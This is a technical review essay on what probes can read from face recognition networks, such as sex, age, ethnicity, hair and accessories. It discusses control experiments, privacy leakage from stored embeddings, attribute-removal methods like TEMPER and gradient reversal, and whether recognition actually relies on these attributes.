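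Krug and Stober used photographs from FairFace, which labels faces by nine age ranges, seven ethnic categories and two sexes. A linear probe classified each photograph into one of the 126 possible combinations. On one full ResNet50 layer, the probe would need 101 million weights, 126 for each of 802,816 values, so they reduced every feature map to at most 8 by 8. They drew up to 128 photographs from each group and used 90% of them for training.

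Probes on the middle layers were the most accurate, while probes on the raw image couldn't separate the groups. Krug and Stober conclude that the networks encode age strongly, and ethnicity and sex less so. But the high accuracies were on the training photographs. Accuracy on new photographs was low in every network, and Krug and Stober acknowledge that the probes "did not generalize to unseen data". Their lists of common mistakes also come from the training photographs. The probes had thousands of inputs and at most 115 training faces per group, so a good fit to the training set is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

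The ranking of the three attributes rests mainly on maps of each group's average activation, in which age made the most visible difference. The probes' mistakes don't clearly support the ranking. Seven of the ten most frequent mistakes for the ResNet50 involved the wrong age and none involved the wrong sex, but there are nine age categories to confuse and only two sexes. A better test would use separate probes for each attribute and compare their accuracy on new faces with that of always guessing the most common category.

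Accuracy on new photographs followed the same trend across layers as accuracy on the training set, so the middle layers probably contain some usable information about these groups. That information can't have come from identity training, because the networks were trained on objects. Krug and Stober didn't test untrained copies, so it is unclear how much of it came from training on objects and how much from the architecture.

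### Controls for an accuracy curve

To credit identity training with an attribute, a researcher would have to draw several curves with the same probe and the same faces:

- **The identity-trained network**, with different people in the training, validation and test sets. If that leaves too few faces for a rare attribute, a second curve with labels shuffled between people gives an idea of the inflation, provided the attribute is stable.
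- **The untrained network**, with several sets of random weights. The probe's penalty should be tuned separately for each network, since a fixed one can hide what random features are able to do. Layers that normalise their inputs need attention too. Kutluozen and colleagues left the ResNet-50 out of their overall counts because its untrained copy still had the default normalisation statistics.
- **The raw pixels**, as a single point before the first layer. A layer that scores lower than this may still be useful, but its accuracy isn't evidence that the network has made the attribute easier to read.
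- **A network trained on something else**, with the same architecture and a similar number of images. Objects would show what general visual training contributes. Faces with labels unrelated to identity would separate experience of faces from learning to tell people apart.

At each layer, studies should report how much accuracy for the identity-trained network exceeds that for an untrained network and for one trained on other face labels, and how much these gaps vary between training runs. A gap over the untrained network shows that training made the attribute easier to read, and a further gap over the network trained on other face labels would tie this to identity training. Where accuracies are equal, a test on new viewpoints or lighting can show whether the networks' features are equally reliable.

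## What the final embedding reveals about a face

Controls that use untrained networks and shuffled labels help explain where a network's information about an attribute came from. The source matters less to someone whose embedding is in a database, because if a probe can read their sex from it, the privacy problem is the same whether identity training or random filters preserved the information.

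The last layer deserves its own experiments because a deployed system stores the embedding for later comparisons and discards the outputs of earlier layers. Anyone who obtains the stored vectors can try to read attributes from them without seeing a photograph. Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) note that researchers have derived sex, age and race directly from embeddings and have reconstructed images of the faces. Because of this risk, researchers are working on ways to hide such attributes, as in *Multi IVE Privacy Enhancement of Multiple Soft Biometrics in Face Embeddings* (Melzi, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2023).

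An attacker also needs labelled embeddings from the same network, because a probe trained on one network's embeddings generally won't work on another's. If the network is publicly available, the attacker can get the embeddings by running CelebA through it.

### Sex, lighting and viewpoint in 140 laser-scanned heads

In everyday photographs, the person, the lighting and the viewpoint all vary at once. Hill, Parde and colleagues controlled all three in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature* (2018, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) by using laser scans of 70 men and 70 women. They rendered each head from five viewpoints, ranging from frontal to 60 degrees to the side, under either ambient light or a spotlight. They ran the 1,400 images through a 101-layer network with the same design as the one Parde and colleagues studied.

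Hill and colleagues mapped the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. The map split roughly into two regions by sex. Within each region, the images of each person formed a cluster, which split into two smaller clusters by lighting. Within those, the images lay in order of viewpoint.

The researchers also trained linear probes and tested them on people who weren't in the training set. They repeated this on a smaller network with an embedding of 320 values.

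| Attribute | 101-layer network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98.2% correct | 91.0% correct |
| Lighting | 95.2% correct | 97.4% correct |
| Viewpoint | 6.3 degrees average error | 7.3 degrees average error |

Always answering 30 degrees would give an average viewpoint error of 17 degrees, so the probes did much better than guessing. The 98.2% accuracy for sex is less certain than one would expect from 1,400 images, because each person appears in ten of them. The 25 errors could all come from three people. Parde and colleagues got 91.1% for sex with everyday photographs.

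The linear probe worked on new people, so the spotlight must move most people's embeddings in a similar direction. The map can't show this, because each person's images could split by lighting even if the spotlight moved each person's embedding in a different direction. In that case, the probe would fail on new people. The movement can be small compared with the distance between two people and still be easy for a probe to detect.

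Hill and colleagues also morphed each face towards the average face, which makes it less distinctive. With 25% of the distinctiveness left, the larger network's identification score fell from 1.00 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. On the map, these faces no longer clustered by person but by viewpoint, lighting and sex.

Hill and colleagues argue that a network can become good at recognising people by reorganising information about the image, without necessarily discarding it. They found that a lot of this information survives in the last layer, but they didn't test earlier layers, so they can't tell how much was lost before it. Dhar and colleagues found that yaw had its lowest expressivity in the embedding. This is compatible with predicting yaw from the embedding to within six degrees on average, because probes on earlier layers might do even better.

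### How many attributes can a probe predict?

Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2021) tested a much longer list of attributes in *On Soft-Biometric Information Stored in Biometric Face Embeddings*. They used embeddings from FaceNet and two later systems, CosFace and ArcFace, which are trained to keep a margin between different people.

*Beyond Identity* (2020), the group's earlier conference paper, covers only FaceNet and ArcFace. It classifies 39 of 113 attributes as "easily-predictable" and 74 as "at least predictable". The 74 include the 39. The classifier predicted the other 35 well only when it was confident.

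| Class | CelebA | LFW | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily predictable | 13 | 26 | 39 |
| Predictable | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Hardly predictable | 12 | 27 | 39 |
| All | 40 | 73 | 113 |

Some of the 113 attributes are duplicates. The total adds CelebA's 40 labels to 73 labels for LFW, the photographs that Liu and colleagues relabelled to make LFWA. At least 35 of the CelebA labels, including sex and eyeglasses, also appear in the LFW list and are counted twice. The abstract of *On Soft-Biometric Information Stored in Biometric Face Embeddings* gives the number of different attributes as 73.

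### Easy and hard predictions

Terhörst and colleagues trained one nonlinear classifier to predict all the attributes in a dataset together, and tested it on people it hadn't seen. They scored it on a hard test, which counts every prediction, and an easy test, which counts only the half that the classifier is most confident about. They call an attribute easily predictable if its balanced accuracy exceeds 90% on the hard test, and predictable if it exceeds 90% only on the easy one.

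To measure confidence, they ran each embedding through the classifier 100 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time. They then calculated

reliability = ½ × (average probability of the predicted class − average difference between passes).

If every pass gives a probability of 0.9, the reliability is 0.45. If the passes alternate between 1.0 and 0.6, the reliability falls to 0.3, because the average is lower and the probabilities vary.

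Terhörst and colleagues treat the easy test as simulating near-ideal conditions, since blurred or turned faces tend to produce unstable predictions. But the test may also leave out faces with ambiguous attributes, such as hair between brown and black. An attribute can therefore count as predictable even if a classifier often gets it wrong for ordinary photographs. This is still a privacy problem, because an attacker could use the same stability measure to decide which predictions to trust.

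Choosing confident predictions can lower balanced accuracy for rare attributes. For bangs in LFW, the balanced accuracy from ArcFace embeddings was 64.1% on the hard test but 50.0%, or chance, on the easy one. The classifier was probably most confident about faces without bangs.

The LFW results are also less reliable. LFW's labels are scores from another classifier, and Terhörst and colleagues removed 51.7% of them to keep only clear cases. This probably helps explain why Pointy Nose is easily predictable on LFW but hardly predictable on CelebA. Some attributes had very few examples left, with only ten goatees in the test set.

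The table classifies each attribute by the result from whichever embedding predicted it better, usually FaceNet. With ArcFace alone, 10 CelebA attributes would be easily predictable instead of 13. The difference was much larger on LFW, where accuracy for the Asian label was 95.5% with FaceNet and 66.2% with ArcFace. Terhörst and colleagues suggest that ArcFace stores attributes in more complex patterns, which a classifier needs more data to learn. The results for sex support this, since ArcFace scored 98.4% on CelebA but only 83.9% on the much smaller LFW.

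Terhörst and colleagues point out that a low score is weak evidence that an embedding lacks an attribute. Their classifier couldn't reliably predict blur, for example, although earlier researchers had predicted image quality from embeddings.

### Why hair, beards and glasses remain readable

These are some of the balanced accuracies on CelebA when every prediction counts:

| Attribute | FaceNet | ArcFace |
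|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.9% | 98.4% |
| Eyeglasses | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| Wearing Hat | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Goatee | 93.4% | 91.8% |
| Blond Hair | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| Smiling | 80.1% | 71.7% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| Pointy Nose | 71.7% | 69.3% |
| Oval Face | 63.4% | 61.9% |

Terhörst and colleagues expected permanent features, such as the shape of the nose, to be the easiest to predict. They were surprised that hairstyles, beards and accessories were easier, because face recognition systems are supposed to be robust to changes in these. *Beyond Identity* says that entangled patterns in the embedding make attributes such as baldness, bangs and goatees easy to learn, but this doesn't explain why the network encodes them at all. Terhörst and colleagues leave that question to future work.

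The final embedding probably retains attributes such as hairstyle partly because a network doesn't need to discard them to recognise someone with a new hairstyle. Hill and colleagues' embedding was almost perfect at identification and still contained information about the lighting. A beard or hairstyle also often lasts for years, so it can help to match two photographs of the same person. The five attributes that became harder to predict with depth in Diniz and William Robson Schwartz's ResNet50s, such as Smiling and Blurry, all scored below 81% here.

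The low scores for permanent features may again be due more to the labels than to the embeddings, since even Zhang and colleagues' rebalanced network reached only about 70% on Oval Face.

Sex also accounts for some of the high scores. Few men in CelebA wear lipstick. Suppose that none do, and that 42% of the faces are men and 47% wear lipstick. A probe that detected only sex could label every woman as wearing lipstick. It would classify all the lipstick wearers correctly and 42/53, or 79%, of the other faces, for a balanced accuracy of about 90%. FaceNet's actual score was 92.8%, which is little evidence that the embedding contains information about lipstick beyond what sex predicts. For a rare attribute that only men have, labeling every man as having it gives a balanced accuracy of only about 80%. The score for goatees was 93.4%, so the embedding must contain information about the beard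 itself or something else that goes with it.

### Inferring sex and ethnicity with frozen face recognition networks

Information that is a privacy risk in a stored embedding can also help auditors check whether a system works equally well for different groups. For this, they often need software to estimate the sex and ethnicity of the people in a dataset. Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, built such software by freezing face recognition networks and training classifiers on their embeddings. They used 100,000 labelled images from the BUPT collection, with four ethnic categories: Asian, Black, Indian and White.

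They compared a linear classifier with a nonlinear one, a support vector machine that gives more weight to stored examples closer to the new embedding. They also tested FairFace, a widely used network trained directly on demographic labels. RFW and BFW are separate test collections.

| Method | Ethnicity, RFW | Ethnicity, BUPT | Sex, BFW | Sex, BUPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 88.1% | 82.3% | 96.3% | 98.1% |
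| ResNet-34, whole network trained on BUPT labels | 77.8% | 89.4% | 93.8% | 96.7% |
| Frozen ResNet-34, nonlinear | 91.8% | 88.7% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Frozen 50-layer network, linear | 90.7% | 88.0% | 95.0% | 96.9% |
| Frozen 50-layer network, nonlinear | 95.2% | 92.5% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

The two ResNet-34 rows are the fairest comparison because the architecture and labelled images are the same. Training the whole network on demographic labels gave slightly better results for ethnicity on new images from BUPT, but the frozen network was 14 points better on RFW. Features learned to recognise people seem to transfer better to photographs from other sources, although the frozen network had also seen about a million more images during identity training.

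On RFW, the nonlinear classifier roughly halved the linear one's error rate, from 9.3% to 4.8%. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues conclude that flat boundaries don't fully separate the four ethnic categories in the embedding. A privacy assessment that used only linear probes would therefore underestimate what an attacker could learn. Most of the information is still available to a linear probe, which is right 90.7% of the time, while guessing would be right only 25% of the time if the four categories were equally common.

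### Consistency across photographs of one person

A person's recorded ethnicity doesn't change between photographs, so a good classifier should give the same answer every time. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues measured this with entropy. If pₖ is the share of a person's photographs that the classifier puts in category k, and there are C categories, the person's score is

−(1/ln C) × Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ.

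The score is 0 if every photograph of a person gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly over all the categories. With four categories, someone whose photographs get the label White nine times and Asian once scores 0.23. The researchers average the scores over everyone in the dataset.

For ethnicity, the frozen 50-layer network with the nonlinear classifier scored 0.08 on BFW and 0.09 on BUPT, compared with 0.19 and 0.22 for FairFace. For sex, it scored 0.12 and 0.07. The paper lists FairFace's scores for sex as 0.19 and 0.22, the same as for ethnicity, which looks like a copying error. A classifier that is 98.05% accurate on sex can't score above about 0.14 if everyone has the same number of photographs.

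Accuracy is better evidence than consistency of what the embedding contains. A classifier that called everyone White would get a perfect consistency score of 0 without being accurate. Consistency is also partly a by-product of identity training, since even a classifier trained on random labels could give consistent answers on a good embedding. The consistency test is still useful for auditors who want stable labels.

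### Embeddings from a commercial system

Most of these experiments used networks that researchers had trained themselves or downloaded. *Identification of Facial Features in Face Templates Using Deep Neural Network Models* (Malickas, Stefanovič and Ramanauskaitė, 2026) analyzes 115,023 embeddings from commercial software by Neurotechnology, where Malickas works. Each embedding has 512 values, and most come from different people.

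Their best neural network classified sex with 93.0% accuracy on a balanced dataset. That figure is slightly optimistic because they selected the network from 48 training runs by its accuracy on held-out embeddings. But most runs scored above 91%.

The best accuracy for race was 72.5% with five equally common categories, where guessing would give 20%. This is much lower than the 2025 results for ethnicity, but the task was harder. The people in the photographs had declared their own race, and the categories included Latino, which had the lowest accuracy. The embeddings and classifiers were different too, so the gap doesn't show that the commercial software protects privacy better.

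Age was the hardest attribute to predict, with a best accuracy of 65.5% across six age groups. Half of the people were in their twenties, so always choosing that group would score 50.3%. The best network never predicted the youngest or oldest group. Malickas and colleagues suggest that the software discards age because it isn't relevant to identity, but they also recognise that the predictions followed the group sizes. FaceNet embeddings predicted CelebA's Young label with 85.5% balanced accuracy, so identity training doesn't always remove age information. Rebalancing the age groups would help show whether the commercial embeddings contain less information about age.

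## Whether recognition uses the attributes that can be read out

Diniz and Schwartz found that probes predict hats and eyeglasses very easily from their ResNet50s, and concluded that the networks use these attributes to recognise people. Dhar and colleagues made a similar inference when they used each attribute's expressivity to rank its relevance.

It is reasonable to infer that an attribute probably helps to match faces if a probe can still read it in the last layer, because training should gradually remove information that doesn't help.

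But training puts little pressure on a network to remove information that causes no errors. For example, Hill and colleagues could still read out the lighting from embeddings of laser-scanned heads, although every head appeared under both kinds of lighting, so lighting couldn't help tell the heads apart. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

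### Removing the attribute

A more direct test is to remove the attribute from a layer's output and check whether the network gets worse at its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) did this with BERT, a language model. In their illustrative example, they remove the part of speech from BERT's representation of the word "ran", pass the rest to the layer that predicts words, and measure how the predictions change. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with the property's importance for the task.

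The removal uses the weights w of a linear probe. It subtracts from each output h the part that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (w·h/‖w‖²) w.

If w is (3, 4) and h is (2, 1), then h̃ is (0.8, −0.6), which gives a weighted sum of zero. This probe now gives every face the same score. A new probe may find the attribute in another direction, so the procedure removes that direction too and repeats until new probes can't find the attribute. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the method assumes that it can erase the attribute without removing other information.

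The embedding is the natural place to test whether a face recognition system uses an attribute. The system compares whole embeddings, so every attribute that changes an embedding affects the comparison, but it could make the decisions better or worse. Suppose one value of the embedding is 1 for faces with glasses and 0 for the rest. It adds 1 to the squared distance whenever only one of the two photographs shows glasses. About 6.5% of CelebA faces wear them, so this happens in 2 × 0.065 × 0.935, or 12%, of pairs showing two random people. On average, the value helps to separate people if it happens in a smaller share of pairs showing the same person. Smiling is less likely to help, because photographs of two random people differ in it about half the time, and so do two photographs of someone who smiles in half of them.

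### Which attributes shape the embedding

Leroy and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. They ran photographs of 1,965 people from CelebA through five networks. For each attribute, they compared the distances between faces with the same label to the distances between faces with different labels, using one photograph per person so that identity would not affect the distances. Attributes that varied less between photographs of the same person tended to make more difference to distance, with correlations of −0.57 to −0.66.

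This supports the inference, but CelebA has many labelling errors, which could produce the same pattern. Random errors make an attribute appear to vary between photographs of one person and also weaken its relationship with distance.

Leroy and colleagues also generated faces in which they could change one attribute at a time, and studied how the embedding moved. Their measure, *invariance energy*, is

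average of 1 − v(e)·v(e′),

where v(e) is the direction in which embedding e moves as the attribute changes, rescaled to length one, and e′ is a nearby embedding of the same person. The energy is 0 if all the embeddings move in the same direction and about 1 if they move in unrelated directions. Leroy and colleagues interpret a low energy as sensitivity to the attribute. Head angle and age had the lowest energies, and attributes such as contrast and illumination had the highest.

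In a test of the measure, training networks further on generated faces in which only one attribute varied raised that attribute's energy more than training on faces that varied in any other attribute, so the measure does track invariance. However, it does not depend on how far the embeddings move, so an attribute that shifts every embedding by a tiny amount in the same direction has an energy of 0.

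Leroy and colleagues checked that the changes were of the same order as the usual distances between photographs of one person. In an ArcFace network, these distances average 0.29, compared with 1.00 for different people. The changes therefore moved the embeddings noticeably, but usually not far enough for one person to be mistaken for another. A network can also be sensitive to an attribute without using it for recognition. Head angle, for example, varies between photographs of one person, so a network's sensitivity to it is more likely to be a failure to ignore it than an aid to recognition.

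### Editing stored embeddings

One can also change the stored embedding, which biometrics researchers call a *template*, instead of the photograph. Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) did this in *SCOUT* with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of about 32 directions, on average, from a learned list of 8,192. They then looked for directions that matched descriptions such as "bald person", using CLIP to score how well each photograph fitted the description.

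To edit an embedding x, they add a direction d of length one and rescale the result to length one:

x′ = (x + αd)/‖x + αd‖.

A decoder turns x′ back into a picture of a face, and CLIP scores the picture using descriptions that were not used to choose the direction. With α = 0.4, the average score for baldness rose by between 0.28 and 0.53 in four networks. In the paper's example, the similarity between the original and edited embeddings stayed at about 0.93.

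That similarity shows only how strong the edit was. If d is perpendicular to x, the similarity is 1/√(1 + α²), or 0.93 for α = 0.4, whichever attribute d represents.

Todorov and colleagues also measured how editing affected recognition. They edited one embedding in each pair with α = 1 and used a threshold that wrongly accepts 1% of unedited pairs of different people. Before editing, the four networks rejected 0.20% to 0.33% of same-person pairs. After editing, they rejected 0.41% to 0.43% on average over all the directions, and 0.63% to 0.73% for the worst direction.

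Recognition therefore still works after a large change in one direction, but almost any direction might give this result, so random directions would have been a useful control. With α = 1, an edit at right angles to both embeddings multiplies their similarity by 0.71. In the ArcFace network that Leroy and colleagues measured, this would lower the average similarity between images of the same person from 0.71 to 0.50, still far above the 0.00 for images of different people.

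Editing only one embedding also leaves out the case where two strangers share an attribute. If both embeddings received the same edit, the similarity between strangers would rise from about 0 to 0.5, which could cause false matches. The experiment shows that matching still works when an attribute appears in only one of the two photographs, but it doesn't test whether the attributes already in the embeddings help with matching.

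### Removing sex and ethnicity

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, measured how removing an attribute affects recognition. They compared their own method with ten earlier ones on 512-value embeddings from a frozen ArcFace network. Their aim was privacy protection, but the measurements also bear on whether recognition needs the attribute.

TEMPER replaces the 512 values with a smaller number of weighted sums. It starts from the leading principal components, then adjusts the weights to make a classifier as uncertain as possible about the attribute. A separate training term keeps the sums similar for photographs of the same person.

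Öztürk and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on the transformed embeddings and defined *leakage* as the highest balanced accuracy any of them reached on people not used in training. They measured recognition by the *true match rate*, the share of same-person comparisons that the system accepts, at a threshold that also accepts one in 1,000 comparisons between different people. Without any removal, the true match rate was 97.6%, and leakage was 96.0% for sex and 90.0% for the four ethnic categories.

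The table gives the best true match rate that each method achieved without exceeding a given leakage. Chance is 50% for sex and 25% for ethnicity.

| Method | Sex, leakage up to 52.5% | Sex, up to 60% | Ethnicity, up to 27.5% | Ethnicity, up to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 94.2% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| FaRM, separates the embeddings within each class | 76.7% | 80.0% | not reached | 79.9% |
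| PE-MIU, shuffles blocks of values | 64.7% | 87.9% | not reached | 94.6% |
| Multi-IVE, deletes principal components | 15.7% | 68.8% | 20.8% | 80.8% |
| Leading principal components only | 5.1% | 82.3% | 37.3% | 82.2% |

Multi-IVE, the method of Melzi and colleagues, repeatedly trains decision trees to predict the attributes and deletes the components that the trees rely on most. The method in the last row of the table uses no attribute labels. It keeps only the directions in which embeddings vary most, yet it matches or beats Multi-IVE in three of the four columns. Much of the apparent removal of an attribute can therefore come from reducing the number of dimensions in the embedding.

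Seven of the ten earlier methods aren't in the table. Four of them never brought sex leakage down to 70%, including PASS, which Dhar and others developed in 2021. IVE, the method that Multi-IVE extends, never brought it down to 52.5%, and DVPF reached that level only with a true match rate of 8.2%. PFRNet reduced leakage to chance, but its true match rate was then below 0.1% because it had made nearly all the embeddings alike, removing information about identity as well as sex.

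### A fresh probe may still find the attribute

The classifier that one variant of TEMPER was trained against could predict sex with at most 51.8% balanced accuracy. A new probe trained on the same embeddings reached at least 62.2%. The transformation had learned to counter one classifier without removing all the information about sex that another could use.

Linear removal has a similar problem, since it can leave behind information that nonlinear classifiers detect. LEACE, another of the earlier methods, makes an attribute unpredictable for any linear classifier while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It lowered a linear probe's accuracy for sex from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a nonlinear probe scored 95.8% before and 96.0% after. Amnesic probing also removes linear directions, so if recognition stayed just as good afterward, the network might not need the attribute, or it might still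 be using the information that remained.

Measured leakage can also depend on the data used to train the probe. Öztürk and colleagues trained their main probes on VGGFace2 and tested them on other collections. When they instead trained probes on half of the people in a test collection and tested them on the other half, leakage of ethnicity rose from 36.2% to 53.4% for one TEMPER setting. TEMPER's results for ethnicity are therefore less convincing than they appear in the table.

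### Removing sex also removes other information

Removing an attribute from an embedding can also remove other information that helps recognition, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that the network relied on the attribute. Suppose one value of the embedding reflects the width of the jaw. It averages 1 for men and −1 for women, with a standard deviation of 1 within each sex. Half of its variance comes from the difference between the sexes. Deleting the value to remove sex also removes the other half, which helps to tell men from other men and women from other women.

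In theory, removing an attribute such as sex from an embedding unavoidably reduces verification accuracy. If an embedding always identifies the person and each person has one recorded sex, the embedding also determines sex. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that removing an attribute does reduce accuracy.

Losing information about sex alone should reduce accuracy only slightly, though. With equal numbers of men and women, knowing someone's sex can rule out at most half of the strangers, so losing it could at most double the false matches. In the original embeddings, tightening the threshold to allow a tenth as many false matches lowers the true match rate from 97.6% to 96.3%, so offsetting a doubling would lower it by about 0.4 points. TEMPER lost 15 points when it brought sex leakage close to chance, so nearly all of that loss must have come from losing other information.

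RFW, one of the test collections, gives further evidence of this because it compares people only within the same ethnic category. Ethnicity, as labelled, can't help with those comparisons. But the TEMPER setting that kept ethnicity leakage below 40% lowered the true match rate on RFW from 96.8% to 86.5%. (The threshold there depends on only 12 false matches, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.)

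The most useful comparison holds the length of the embedding fixed. These are results for sex with 42 values:

| Transformation to 42 values | Leakage | True match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading principal components | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| Trained without a penalty for leakage | 66.6% | 93.2% |
| TEMPER, penalty of 3 | 54.5% | 92.1% |
| TEMPER, penalty of 10 | 52.5% | 88.2% |
| TEMPER, penalty of 30 | 51.7% | 81.0% |
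| TEMPER, penalty of 100 | 52.0% | 70.8% |

A penalty of 3 removed most of the remaining leakage and lowered recognition by only about one point. Stronger penalties hardly reduced leakage any further, but they lowered recognition by another 21 points. This suggests that the stronger penalties mostly damaged information other than sex, because if recognition depended heavily on sex, it should have fallen most when leakage did.

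This is good evidence that most of the readable information about sex in these shortened embeddings isn't needed for recognition. That is less certain for the full 512 values, because shortening them to 42 principal components lowered leakage from 96.0% to 70.7% and recognition by 5.6 points, and there is no way to tell how much of the drop in recognition came from losing information about sex. The row without a penalty also leaves out the term that keeps photographs of one person similar, so a penalty of 3 could lower recognition by somewhat more than one point.

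### Training a network to ignore hats or hair

The TEMPER experiments didn't include hats or eyeglasses, the attributes in Diniz and Schwartz's claim. Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing them in *The Good, the Better, and the Best*. They trained face recognition networks to predict some groups of attributes and suppress others.

To suppress an attribute, they used *gradient reversal*. A small classifier receives the embedding and learns to predict the attribute. In ordinary training, the classifier's error signal would flow back into the network and change its features to make the prediction easier. Gradient reversal flips the sign of that signal between the classifier and the network. If raising one value of the embedding would reduce the classifier's error, the reversed signal lowers that value. The network therefore learns features that make the attribute harder to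 predict, even as the classifier continues learning to predict it.

The accessories group contained hats and earrings, and the hair group contained eight attributes such as baldness and bangs. Dias and colleagues averaged verification accuracy over five tests:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Identity only | 84.13% |
| Identity, and predict eye, mouth and nose attributes | 84.66% |
| The same, and also predict hair and accessories | 84.26% |
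| Predict eye, mouth and nose attributes, suppress accessories | 84.74% |
| Predict eye, mouth and nose attributes, suppress hair | 84.04% |

Suppressing accessories raised accuracy by 0.08 points, which is too little to show a benefit, especially as Dias and colleagues don't report repeating the training with different random weights. Still, the absence of a drop is weak evidence against the claim that recognition needs hats. Suppressing hair lowered average accuracy by 0.62 points, and accuracy fell on four of the five tests. The largest drop was 2.15 points, on the test comparing photographs of children.

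This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, since people often keep a hairstyle for longer than they wear a hat. Dias and colleagues suspect that hair is an unreliable shortcut that works because people's hair changes little within these datasets. To check, they trained a classifier to decide from the attribute labels alone whether two photographs show the same person. With only the hair labels, it was 79.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

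That figure may be too high. The classifier still reached 75.1% with only hats and earrings. Even if photographs of the same person never differed in either, about half of all pairs of strangers would have to differ in at least one to produce that score. That seems unlikely when few people wear hats.

Suppression is also limited evidence about how an ordinary network works. Dias and colleagues don't report whether a fresh probe could still predict hats or hair afterwards, so the suppression may have failed. And a network trained to recognise people without relying on hats may work differently from an ordinary one. No experiment suppressed eyeglasses, which were in the eye group with eyebrows and bags under the eyes, so the claim that networks use eyeglasses remains untested here.

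### Unequal accuracy between groups

A network can also represent a sex or ethnic group clearly and still recognise its members as accurately as anyone else. Some researchers nevertheless infer bias from clear representation, arguing that a network is more likely to treat groups unequally if its embeddings separate clearly by sex or ethnicity.

Glüge, Amirian and colleagues (2020), in *How (Not) to Measure Bias in Face Recognition Networks*, tested this inference on three networks with embeddings of different lengths. They used about 40,000 photographs from RFW and counted a face as recognised if the nearest other embedding belonged to the same person. They measured separation partly with the *silhouette coefficient*, which is near 1 when groups form tight, separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap.

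| Embedding length | Silhouette for race | Recognition, Caucasian | Recognition, African | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.062 | 89.1% | 80.0% | 9.1 points |
| 256 | 0.029 | 87.9% | 76.0% | 11.9 points |
| 2,048 | 0.050 | 88.0% | 79.6% | 8.4 points |

The network with the weakest clustering had the largest gap. It also had the weakest clustering by sex and age, and its accuracy differed most between those groups. Glüge and colleagues conclude that they couldn't link clear clusters to strong bias, and that, if anything, clearer clusters went with less bias.

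The negative result is useful, but the opposite relationship depends on one network. For race, the other two networks contradict it, since the one with the clearest clusters had the larger gap. The network with 256 values was also the least accurate overall, and a weaker embedding could cause both poor clustering and larger gaps. None of these networks formed clear clusters by race, since all the silhouettes are close to zero.

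Removing an attribute can still change how errors fall on different groups. With sex leakage down to 57.0%, TEMPER nearly equalised the false match rates for women and men. As a multiple of the two groups' average, the rate fell from 1.35 to 1.04 for women and rose from 0.74 to 0.96 for men. But false rejections rose for both groups and remained more common for women (7.8%) than for men (4.5%).

PE-MIU shuffles the embedding's values without removing any information, yet it brought the two groups' false matches even closer, to 0.98 and 1.02. So information about sex didn't necessarily cause the inequality. Something else about how these methods alter the comparisons may have reduced it.

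### Attributes in the middle layers

Most removal experiments change only the embedding, because privacy researchers want to protect what a system stores. These experiments can't show whether the network used an attribute in earlier layers. An attribute could be most useful well before the layer where it becomes hard to read. For example, a network might estimate the angle of the head in its middle layers, use the estimate to correct its other features, and then discard it. A probe on the embedding would find little information about the angle, even though recognition had depended on it.

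Gradient reversal sends its signal back through the whole network, but it penalises only what a classifier can read from the embedding. The middle layers can therefore keep the attribute as long as later layers make it unreadable to that classifier. Peña and colleagues' removal of expression has the same limitation.

Amnesic probing could test whether recognition uses an attribute by removing it from the output of a middle layer, running the rest of the network, and comparing the resulting embeddings with the originals. In a ResNet50, the attribute would have to be removed after the skip connection rejoins the block, since otherwise the skip connection would carry it past the removal. Removing a random direction with the same variance would show how much damage comes from removing any direction of that size, and new probes trained on the later layers would show whether the attribute was gone.

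*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes *activation patching* as a way to check whether the information a probe has found is enough to produce a behaviour. It complements amnesic probing, which checks what happens without that information. For eyeglasses, one could take photographs of the same person with and without glasses, and copy the activation along the glasses direction from one into the other at a chosen layer. If the final embedding then moved as it does when the person puts on glasses, the later layers must respond to that direction.

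Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers disable part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, so a part with a large role may show only a small effect in these tests. Still, even the basic removal experiment, applied to hats and eyeglasses in the middle layers of a face recognition network, would show more than probes can.
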